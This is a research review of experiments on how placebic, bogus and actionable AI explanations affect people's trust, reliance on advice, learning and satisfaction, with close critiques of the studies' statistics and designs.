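Half of the participants also read what Spillner and colleagues call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. To make them, the researchers picked a random line from each song's lyrics and had ChatGPT use it to justify the prediction. One explanation said that an Austrian song would win because a line about almost being too late suggested determination and perseverance. It also praised the singer's emotive delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

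Bogus explanations differ from placebic ones because they make specific claims that a reader could question. Few readers seem to have questioned them. Most of the 23 people who answered a question about the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that the AI could not have known about the singing. One person noticed that the reasons for different songs contradicted each other.

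The next table compares the two groups. The trust score runs from −2 to 2.

| | No explanation | Bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Share of disagreements in which people switched | 8% | 8% |
| Median trust score | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| People who completed the trust questionnaire | 16 | 15 |

People who read explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but fewer of them ever followed its advice. They were also more critical of its ability to predict the winner of the next contest.

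The evidence for this divergence is weak, as Spillner and colleagues acknowledge. The difference between ten and seven people could easily be due to chance. Also by chance, the group with explanations was better at the task before seeing any AI predictions, with 70% of answers correct against 63%, and had spent longer on its first answers, so its members had less reason to switch. Fewer than half of the participants filled in the trust questionnaire, and those who did may have differed from the others.

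Among people who saw explanations, those who reported more trust tended to switch more often (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.31). A similar comparison is nearly impossible in the other group, because only one of the people who filled in the questionnaire had switched at all. An explanation could therefore raise everyone's ratings a little while more trusting people remained more likely to follow the advice.

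Other behavioural evidence also suggests that the mere presence of an explanation affects trust. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) also had people answer before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, and measured how far they moved towards it. Good predictions had the largest influence, followed by the presence of an explanation, though not necessarily its quality. However, people advised by a poor AI were more sensitive to the quality of the explanations. Mistakes in the advice may have prompted them to read more carefully, as a bigger favour was supposed to do in Langer's copier study.

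The poor explanations in that study did not match the quality of the predictions, so they were not placebic either. In 2025 Shymanski and colleagues observed that very few studies of explainable AI compare against placebic explanations, and recent research on trust has mostly addressed other questions. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, participants preferred concise, actionable explanations to verbose technical ones. But the concise texts were also easier to read, so people may have liked the brevity as much as the content. The researchers acknowledge that relying on self-reported trust limits their conclusions, and suggest adding measures such as response times, eye tracking and whether people correct the system's errors.

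Asking a more specific question can also help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants whether they thought an AI's answer was correct, as well as how far they trusted its outputs. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when someone had accepted a wrong one, which they could not have learned from a trust rating alone. The final questionnaire included the statement "I would rely on the AI system's recommendations". People who agree with it are still predicting their own behaviour, and the Eurovision study gives some reason to check such predictions against what people do.

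## Effects on whether people follow AI advice

People who say they would rely on an AI system follow its advice more often, but the correlation is modest. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between participants' answers to a questionnaire about reliance and how often they took the AI's recommendation, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

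### Ways to measure reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Some researchers instead ask people to rate how much they agree with the advice, but this rating is closer to an opinion than to a decision.

Switching is more informative. Researchers measure it by collecting answers before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes four patterns of reliance in logical reasoning tasks. The table describes these patterns in plainer terms.

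| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer |

A drawback is that people who have committed themselves to an answer may treat advice more critically than they otherwise would.

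Researchers who don't collect first answers can still calculate how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice, both of which appropriate reliance requires. An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive leads people to follow right advice more often but override wrong advice less often.

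### An example with 100 decisions

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that recommends the right answer 80 times. Without explanations, they follow 70% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Explanations raise both figures by ten points, to 80% and 60%. The table shows the results for this AI and for one that is right only 50 times.

| | AI right 80 times: no explanation | AI right 80 times: explanation | AI right 50 times: no explanation | AI right 50 times: explanation |
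|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 | 64 | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 10 | 8 | 25 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 72 | 60 | 60 |

With the better AI, the explanations lead to eight new correct decisions and two new errors. Accuracy rises by six points, although people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. They would have made even more correct decisions, 80 in total, if they had accepted every recommendation without reading it.

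If explanations raise agreement by *d* points on correct and incorrect advice alike, and the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, accuracy changes by *d*(2*a* − 1) points. Accuracy therefore stays the same when the AI is right half the time and falls when it is right less often.

This formula applies when there are only two answers, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice is right. With more options, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose wrongly, so following that advice instead of rejecting it lowers accuracy by less. If people who reject wrong advice find the right answer only half the time, the change in accuracy is *d*(*a* − (1 − *a*)/2), and merely persuasive explanations raise accuracy if the AI is right more than a third of the time.

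A rise in accuracy can therefore come from persuasion alone. To detect better judgment, researchers need to look at right and wrong advice separately. They also need a placebic group to separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of what it says.

### Blurred photographs

Eiband and colleagues had only ten people in their placebic group when they looked at who chose the salad. Pias and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with blurred photographs, in which 12 of the 60 labels were wrong. About 225 people (their paper gives both 224 and 225) received either no explanations, placebic ones or meaningful ones, and rated their agreement with each label on a seven-point scale.

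The effect of explanations depended on the reader. People less comfortable with technology agreed more with the classifier when it gave no explanation than when it gave either kind. So did people higher in neuroticism, the tendency to experience anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. People low in neuroticism agreed about equally in all three groups. The researchers had also expected conscientious people to prefer meaningful explanations, but found no significant difference.

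Placebic and meaningful explanations had similar effects. With each one-unit increase in comfort with technology, the effect on agreement, compared with no explanation, rose by 0.21 for placebic text and 0.27 for meaningful text. With each one-unit increase in neuroticism, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13, respectively. The presence of an explanation seems to have mattered more to these users than its content. The differences between the two kinds of text are smaller than the standard errors of the estimates, but the researchers did not run an equivalence test, so content may still have had a modest effect.

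Shymanski and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that placebic explanations "strongly improved agreement" compared with no explanation. The workshop paper by Pias and colleagues does not report a general rise. It describes how the effect of explanations varied with personality and comfort with technology, but does not give average agreement for the three groups. Among people who were uncomfortable with technology, explanations reduced agreement.

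The paper also does not separate agreement with right labels from agreement with wrong ones, so readers cannot tell whether anyone relied on the classifier appropriately. Pias and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations for users with high neuroticism and little comfort with technology, which assumes that more agreement is better. But if explanations had led anxious users to doubt only the 12 wrong labels, their average agreement would also have fallen, even though they were using the classifier more sensibly.

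### Medical students and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, did separate right advice from wrong. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions, and asked them to choose among five medicines in each case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the medicines, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Half of the students also read the model's reasoning, such as what the patient's cholesterol results implied for the choice of medicine.

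The researchers defined accuracy as the share of points a student put on the correct medicine. When the advice was right, explanations raised average accuracy by 6.3 points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised accuracy overall by about 3.3 points. Another version of the paper, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the gain and loss as 4.3 and 4.6 points in its abstract, but its results table has the same 6.3 and 4.9.

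That version also breaks the results down by whether the student's first choice was correct. The table shows average accuracy after the advice.

| First choice | Advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations made the most difference when either the student or the AI was right, but not both. They added 13.8 points when the AI was right and took away 14.4 when the student was right. Students who had chosen the correct medicine and then read a well-argued case for another mostly moved their points to the wrong medicine, even more than students who saw only the recommendation.

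Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. A student who has no idea and puts 20 points on each medicine should move to 73 points on the recommended one if the AI is right 73% of the time. If the student instead moves to 88 points, they are treating the AI as right 88% of the time. For students with other starting beliefs, the researchers used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to calculate the accuracy that would justify the change.

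When the advice was right, students who saw no explanation treated the AI as 83.9% accurate, and those who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate, about 15 points too high. The researchers emphasize the second figure, but explanations added only about four points to an overestimate that was already substantial.

Half of the students saw the advice as probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, which might have made them more cautious. In this group, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that giving probabilities makes the harm worse. However, the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the 3.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment still gives little reason to think that probabilities protect users.

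The experiment had no placebic group, so it is unclear whether the laboratory values and drug facts persuaded students or whether students find any explained recommendation more convincing. A placebic explanation might have read, "Medicine B is the best choice because it suits this patient's needs." If this had persuaded students as much as the detailed reasoning did, the medical content would have added nothing to the persuasion. This matters to designers because improving the reasoning could help if its content is the problem, but would help little if students respond mainly to its presence.

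### Used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect of explanations. They showed 240 people 16 used-car listings each and asked whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. An AI system that was right 75% of the time gave its verdict on each price. Some participants saw only this overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Half of each group also received written explanations, but no group received placebic ones.

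Because there were only two possible answers, the researchers could measure appropriate reliance as the share of correct final decisions. Explanations raised this share from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall verdict and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who saw all three verdicts.

Across both groups, explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate of overriding wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. Explanations may still have affected overriding, since the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to roughly 32% or a rise to roughly 44%.

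The gain in correct decisions could have occurred without explanations improving people's judgment. If people had followed all advice 4.7 points more often, whether right or wrong, the formula from the example gives a gain of about 2.4 points, close to the observed average of about 3. Mishra and colleagues make the same point, and found no evidence that the effect of explanations on following advice depended on whether the advice was right.

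Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI's advice. Instead, they overrode correct advice in about 21% of all decisions and wrong advice in about 10%. In this setting, almost anything that made people follow the advice more often, including an empty explanation, would have improved their results.

Seeing the separate verdicts also made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among people who did not see the verdicts. The change occurred when the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details matched. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. A match therefore looked like support for the advice but gave no information about whether it was correct, much like a placebic reason.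 Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment it is often sensible to take agreement between two sources as a good sign.

### Advice that is right half the time

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested a case in which persuading people to follow the advice should not help them. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The original model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with some of the data it received until half of its recommendations were wrong. Along with the recommendation, 102 participants saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the prediction. The other 98 saw only the recommendation, and nobody received a placebic explanation.

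After seeing the advice, participants corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times on average and gave up a right answer 1.0 times, so the advice reduced their correct decisions by about 0.4 out of 12. This does not show that they found bad advice more convincing than good advice, because people whose first answers are mostly right have more right answers to give up than wrong ones to correct.

The randomized comparison suggests that explanations do harm, but it is inconclusive. Based on a calculation from the published correlations, people given explanations abandoned a right answer about 0.3 more times on average over the 12 tasks than people without them. The *p*-value is about 0.14, so this difference could well be due to chance. The average number of mistakes people corrected differed by less than 0.1 between the groups.

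Matschak and colleagues draw their main conclusions from a questionnaire that participants filled in after the tasks. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with giving up more right answers. But among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. The researchers interpret this to mean that transparency may help people recognize bad advice, but also encourages them to trust the system and leave the decision to it.

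This is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the beliefs. Someone who had just changed several answers to match the AI might describe it as competent to justify switching, in which case the switching would have caused the belief. A placebic group would have provided a useful test, because empty text might also make a system seem competent but would give people no information to help them spot its mistakes.

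### Explanations that people can check

Some explanations have reduced over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The explanation highlighted the AI's route. In the first experiment, the highlighting made no difference to over-reliance in easy and medium mazes, but an exploratory analysis found that it improved accuracy in hard ones. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking the advice. Tracing a marked route through a hard maze is much quicker than finding one, but people can check the answer to an easy maze without help.

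The first experiment compared highlighted routes with recommendations alone, not with placebic explanations. But the mere presence of an explanation is unlikely to account for the benefit in hard mazes unless it made people look more carefully, because a placebic explanation such as "This is the best exit because it leads out of the maze" gives them no route to trace.

Whether an explanation argues for or against the AI's advice also seems to matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which describe how the AI's recommendation might be wrong. Showing them when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance in almost all the settings tested, and showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance. If people responded only to the form of an explanation, an argument against the advice should have made them follow the advice more.

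### Wrong reasons for right advice

Early evidence on whether an explanation's content matters came from explanations that were irrelevant or wrong. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and concluded that even irrelevant details could make people follow a machine's predictions more often. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) cites this result to support its own finding that explanations made people's judgments of news stories more uniform. But average agreement was about the same with and without explanations, so the greater uniformity is not evidence that people relied on the system more.

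*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) found that poor explanations can also make people less likely to agree with an AI. In its experiment on recognizing activities in videos, people agreed with the AI most often when it gave accurate explanations, less often when it gave none, and least often when it gave poor ones. The AI's answers were equally accurate in all three groups.

The results may differ because the tasks did. People are generally bad at spotting fake reviews, so participants may not have known which words should matter, whereas anyone watching a video can see when an explanation doesn't fit it. Neither experiment used strictly placebic explanations.

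Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, examined wrong explanations by pairing them with advice that was always right. They asked 160 people to classify the architecture of 12 buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants worked without AI, with advice alone, with advice and a correct explanation, or with advice and an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the picture but described them as signs of the wrong style.

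People without AI identified 60.8% of the buildings correctly. The figures were 87.9% with advice alone, 92.5% with correct explanations and 86.0% with incorrect ones. Since the advice was always right, the last three figures are also how often people followed it.

The difference between correct and incorrect explanations was significant, so at least some participants must have taken in what the explanations meant. The difference between incorrect explanations and none was not significant, but with 40 people in each group and no placebic explanations, the experiment could not rule out an effect from the mere presence of text. Receiving an explanation might have increased compliance while its errors reduced it, so that the two effects nearly cancelled out.

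Spitzer and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect explanations misled people who knew little about birds when they tried to identify birds. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found that explanations that did not match the advice led to inappropriate reliance among people solving logic puzzles.

In studies of over-reliance, checking the explanation and rejecting the advice usually counts as a success. In the architecture experiment, the same behaviour led to mistakes. Participants could open a description of each style and compare it with the explanation, and those who noticed a mismatch had good reason to doubt a correct answer. A placebic explanation would have given them no such reason, so on this task it might have led to better decisions than a detailed explanation containing a mistake.

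## Effects on what people learn and how well they decide alone

People who follow good advice make good decisions while they have it, but they don't necessarily learn anything. In both of their 2025 experiments, Shymanski and colleagues took the AI's help away before testing people, so the test results measure learning, meaning what people could do alone, rather than reliance on the AI's advice.

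Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI help improves or harms later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI help with 12 fraction problems and then lost it for the test. They solved fewer test problems and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout. The study excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could avoid exclusion by submitting the AI's answers. More weak participants may therefore have remained in that group.

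*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found the opposite in cancer diagnosis. After 15 cases with AI help, people judged new cases alone with 87.7% accuracy, against 77.8% for people who had never had help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. But people chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been worse at the puzzles from the start.

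Shymanski and colleagues asked a narrower question in their two experiments. All participants could see correct answers during practice, and the groups differed in what explanation, if any, came with those answers.

### Forks and pins

The chess puzzles taught two tactics, the fork and the pin. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. All participants first read a page with examples of both tactics, so even the group without explanations knew what to look for. The actionable explanations mainly showed where the tactic was in each position.

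Each puzzle required two correct moves, with a reply by the computer in between. During practice, the AI agent recommended a move when the user made a mistake, and two of the three groups also received a reason for it. After up to ten practice puzzles, users had up to five test puzzles without recommendations or reasons. Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle with the formula

score = 1/√(moves × seconds).

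A user who finds both moves without a mistake in 30 seconds scores 1/√60, or 0.129. If the user makes two mistakes and finishes in the same time, the number of moves rises to four and the score falls to 1/√120, or 0.091. A user who makes no mistakes but takes a minute also scores 0.091.

The table gives the average scores.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
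| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Change | −7.3% | −21.3% | +2.2% |

On the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (0.129 versus 0.102, *p* = 0.024). For a puzzle solved without mistakes, that is the difference between taking 30 seconds and taking 48. The actionable group scored only 0.019 higher than the group without explanations, a difference that was not significant, though the researchers say it was close. The 0.019 is the sum of the content effect (0.027) and the presence effect (−0.008).

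Shymanski and colleagues suggest that placebic explanations made users confident without teaching them anything, and that such explanations can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weak. The placebic group did not score significantly lower on the test than the group without explanations, and the researchers did not measure confidence. The placebic group's score fell more between practice and test, but more than half of that difference comes from its higher starting point. It was 0.011 ahead of the no-explanation group in practice and 0.008 behind on the test.

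The score also combines accuracy with speed, so a higher score could mean that someone who had read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" made fewer mistakes in the next puzzle or only that they found the answer sooner. Users had little reason to hurry, because the bonus for a test puzzle depended only on finishing within the time limit and avoiding mistakes, each of which reduced it by 20% of the maximum. A careful user who checked every move could earn the full bonus and still get a low score. Reporting mistakes and time separately would make it clearer what people had learned.

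### Which test attempts counted

The researchers excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 933 of 959 practice attempts but only 208 of 371 test attempts, and it reduced the number of test users from 97 to 70.

Many users had apparently tried one move after another until something worked, and the researchers wanted to keep only thoughtful attempts. But their rule also removes people who tried and failed. If someone learned nothing during practice and gave up on a test puzzle, that failure is evidence about learning, yet the group's average excludes it.

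The filter kept about 56% of test attempts in every group, so it did not obviously favour any of them, but it kept 81% of the users in the placebic group, compared with 69% in the group without explanations and 68% in the actionable group. With about 30 people per group, this difference could easily be due to chance. But if the filter removed more weak players from the actionable group, that group's average would look too good. The researchers could have checked this by scoring unfinished puzzles as zero and repeating the analysis, but they report significance tests only for the filtered scores.

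Another problem is what the analysis counted as an observation. The 208 attempts came from 70 people, or about three each, and the researchers appear to have treated every attempt as independent. But a strong player tends to do well on all three puzzles, so the second and third add less information than puzzles from new people would. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

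where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's scores. Suppose ρ is 0.3, an invented but plausible figure. The design effect is then about 1.6, and the 208 attempts are worth about 130 independent ones. The *p*-value for actionable against placebic explanations would rise from 0.024 to about 0.1.

The correction matters even more for the practice scores, where each person contributed about nine attempts. The placebic group scored significantly higher in practice than the group without explanations, also with a *p* of 0.024. With the same ρ, *p* would rise to about 0.3, so the apparent benefit of placebic explanations during practice may well be due to chance. Averaging each person's scores before comparing people would avoid the problem.

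If the clock kept running while the screen was blurred, the blurring would have lowered practice scores in the two explanation groups. It cannot explain why the placebic and actionable groups had different test results, because both saw the blurred screen. It may have made that difference larger than it would be in ordinary software, though, since a blurred screen makes a message hard to ignore.

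### Choosing a pension age

The Social Security experiment gives firmer evidence. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and split them into three groups of 63. They averaged each person's errors before comparing the groups, so each person counts as one observation.

The ten test cases required 18 filing ages because married couples needed two. The error for each was the number of years between the chosen age and the best one, from 0 to 8.

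| | Average error in practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

These errors are fairly large, since someone who answered 66 every time would never have been wrong by more than four years. Even with actionable explanations, people were far from mastering the task.

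The researchers also compared the bonuses people earned on the test. The next table gives the *p*-values for both measures, adjusted for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Test error | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable and placebic | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Actionable and none | 0.073 | 0.036 |
| Placebic and none | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Actionable explanations clearly worked better than placebic ones, with about half a year less error (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.9 years). Both groups had an AI agent that gave reasons after each practice case, so the presence of an agent or text cannot explain the difference.

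The advantage over no explanation is less certain, because it was significant for the bonus but not for the error. The two measures treat large mistakes differently. Each year of error reduced the bonus by a quarter of its maximum, so an answer four or more years off earned nothing. Suppose one person gets one age exactly right and misses another by eight years, while a second person misses both by four. Their average errors are the same, but the first earns half the maximum bonus and the second earns nothing. The actionable group may therefore have given more answers that were exactly or nearly right, but also some that were far off. The researchers did not specify either measure as the main one.

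Placebic explanations apparently taught people nothing. In equivalence tests, the placebic and no-explanation groups differed by less than half a year in error (*p* = 0.036) and by less than a tenth of the maximum in bonus (*p* = 0.001).

Half a year is a wide margin here. Actionable explanations had an advantage of only 0.35 years over no explanations, and if a gain of that size matters, an equal loss should too. The 90% confidence interval implied by the test is consistent with placebic explanations having increased error by as much as about 0.47 years. The result is good evidence that they did not help much, but it does not rule out modest harm.

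All three groups improved between practice and the test, by 0.36 years without explanations, 0.31 with placebic ones and 0.43 with actionable ones. The actionable group was already ahead during practice, perhaps because an explanation of the first case helped with the second. Some of its lead could also be due to chance differences between the participants in each group. A test before practice would have shown how well each group did at the start.

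The group without explanations could also learn from the best ages, which everyone saw after each practice and test answer. Such examples can be enough for people to learn from. In *Tool and Trainer?*, one group saw only the spots the AI had marked and its estimate of how likely cancer was, without an explanation of which features mattered. When they later worked alone, they were 82.4% accurate, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had AI help.

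### When people read the explanation

In both experiments, people tried to answer before they saw an explanation. Much decision-support software shows the recommendation and the reason together at the start, and people may learn less that way.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, one to test what people already knew, one with some form of help and one to test what they had learned. They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement each person achieved. For example, someone who goes from 50% correct to 66% has gained 16 of a possible 50 percentage points, or 0.32.

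The explanations were short facts such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", which people could apply to other meals. The table compares each of four ways of presenting these facts with telling people only whether they were right.

| How people received the explanation | Learning | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback alone |
|---|---|---|
| With the correct result, after answering | 0.325 | 0.189 |
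| With an AI recommendation, before answering | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| With an AI recommendation, after a first answer | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| From the AI without a recommendation, before answering | 0.342 | 0.138 |

Only the first and last methods produced significantly more learning than right-or-wrong feedback. The result for the last method also held when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. People seem to have learned from the explanation when it came as feedback on their answer, or when they needed it to work out an answer. When the AI gave them an answer along with the explanation, they could accept the answer without thinking through the reasoning.

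The third row is a little surprising, because those people had already committed to an answer, as participants in the pension study had. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people read feedback on their performance more carefully than optional advice. They told their participants that the AI was usually but not always right, whereas the pension study presented the best age as a fact and showed the user's error beside it.

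The results from Tulsa therefore apply best to tutoring and practice. They are weaker evidence about an adviser that gives its recommendation first. In that case, even a good actionable explanation might teach little. Gajos and Mamykina did not include placebic explanations, so their experiments cannot show how much of the learning depended on the explanations' content.

An explanation's content can still matter when the recommendation comes first, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters, first alone, then 14 times under one of five conditions, and then alone again. Four of the conditions included an AI, which was right about 71% of the time.

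Some participants read explanations that listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Others read contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the one most people would probably make. One character, Natalie, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would have picked resistance training for her, so the contrastive explanation focused on why pilates, the AI's choice, was better for flexibility.

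On the final test, people who had practised without AI chose correctly 32% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had read ordinary explanations and 47% for those who had read contrastive ones. These figures are adjusted for people's scores at the start. The difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations was significant, but the difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not.

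Both kinds of explanation contained real information that people could apply to later cases. The contrastive ones probably taught more because they addressed a mistake the reader was likely to make, whereas a sentence saying that pilates builds muscle doesn't help a reader who already knows it.

### Whether users were equally satisfied

According to the abstract of the Social Security paper, users rated placebic and actionable explanations "as equally satisfying". The data support this for one of the three scales in the final survey. Each scale is the average of a person's agreement with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. The table compares the two kinds of explanation. A low *p*-value in the last column is evidence that their ratings were practically the same.

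| Scale | Sample statement | *p* for a difference | *p* for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | "The practice section prepared me well for the test section" | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | "I enjoyed the AI agent" | 0.84 | 0.048 |
| Explanatory power | "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better" | 0.091 | 0.42 |

Satisfaction with the agent only just passed the equivalence test, which used a margin of half a point. With a margin of 0.45, the *p*-value would have been about 0.07.

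On the other two scales, the actionable explanations got somewhat higher ratings. The published effect sizes imply a difference of about 0.3 points for satisfaction with practice and 0.4 for explanatory power. The 95% confidence interval for explanatory power is about −0.1 to 1.0, so the true difference could be zero or as large as a full point. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the results on this scale show neither a difference nor equivalence.

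They still count their prediction about satisfaction as confirmed, although satisfaction with practice failed the equivalence test. Their reason is that people who did better on the test were more satisfied with the practice. But if actionable explanations improve performance, and better performance makes people more satisfied, then actionable explanations increase satisfaction at least indirectly, which counts against their prediction. Given how closely satisfaction and error were related, the difference in error between the two groups predicts a satisfaction gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the observed gap of 0.23.

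The chess study is weaker on this point because it has no equivalence tests. Shymanski and colleagues inferred that placebic and actionable explanations were equally satisfying because the groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.50 for the practice and 0.85 for the agent). Only 32 people in the placebic group and 35 in the actionable group answered the survey. If their ratings varied as much as those in the pension study, the data could not rule out a difference of about 0.7 points in either direction.

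Both papers also predicted that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than no explanation. This was the main premise of the chess study, which was designed to show that nearly any explanation raises satisfaction. Neither experiment found a significant increase. In the chess study, people without explanations tended to be the most satisfied, though the differences could be due to chance.

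In the pension study, people who got no explanation had no agent to rate, so they could be compared with the others only on satisfaction with the practice section (*p* = 0.61). The researchers suggest that other parts of the study may have been pleasant enough to hide any benefit. They suspect that the interruptions in the chess study annoyed people.

Users of the meal app, by contrast, trusted it considerably more when it gave them placebic explanations. The difference between trust and satisfaction may fully explain this contrast, but the tasks also differed. People solving a chess puzzle can see whether the recommended move works, and the pension study showed participants the best age and the error, whereas users of the meal app had little besides the text to judge it by.

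### What the ratings say about learning

The pension study also compared each person's ratings with their average test error. A negative correlation means that people with larger errors tended to give lower ratings.

| Scale | Correlation with test error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | −0.39 | 15% |
| Explanatory power | −0.32 | 10% |
| Satisfaction with the agent | −0.07 | Less than 1% |

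The first two correlations are statistically significant. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived explanatory power are unreliable signs of a good explanation because they depend on how well people do. But these explanations were meant to help people do well, so a rating that tends to be higher among people who perform better contains some information about learning, though imprecise.

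The correlations are therefore evidence against the claim that ratings are uninformative, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that ratings are a poor substitute for a test, which is closer to what the researchers recommend. Whether people enjoyed the agent, however, was almost unrelated to how well they had done.

Participants saw their error and the bonus they had earned after each test answer, and they filled in the survey only after the whole test. Those who had seen themselves do well had an obvious reason to agree that the practice section was good preparation, so the correlation may show only that people knew their results. To find out whether people can tell how much an explanation has taught them, researchers would have to collect the ratings between practice and the test.

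Some evidence suggests that such ratings would be less accurate. In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much people had learned and how competent they felt. People who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less (*r* = −0.09).

Ratings can also be an insensitive way to compare two explanations, even when they are related to performance across individuals. If the true difference in perceived explanatory power between placebic and actionable explanations is the observed 0.30 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference in test error was nearly twice as large in standard deviations, so about 50 people per group would be enough. The study had 63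 per group, which was enough to detect the difference in test error but probably too few to detect the one in ratings.

### Measuring performance beside satisfaction

The argument for measuring people's performance as well as their opinions is older than the work on actionable explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that people may prefer the explanation that helps them less.

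Participants looked at photographs of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. In one half of the session it justified the answer with four photographs of similar meals, and in the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw both kinds of explanation.

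People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with photographs), and 63% preferred that version. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredients. A designer who chose by these ratings would have picked the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

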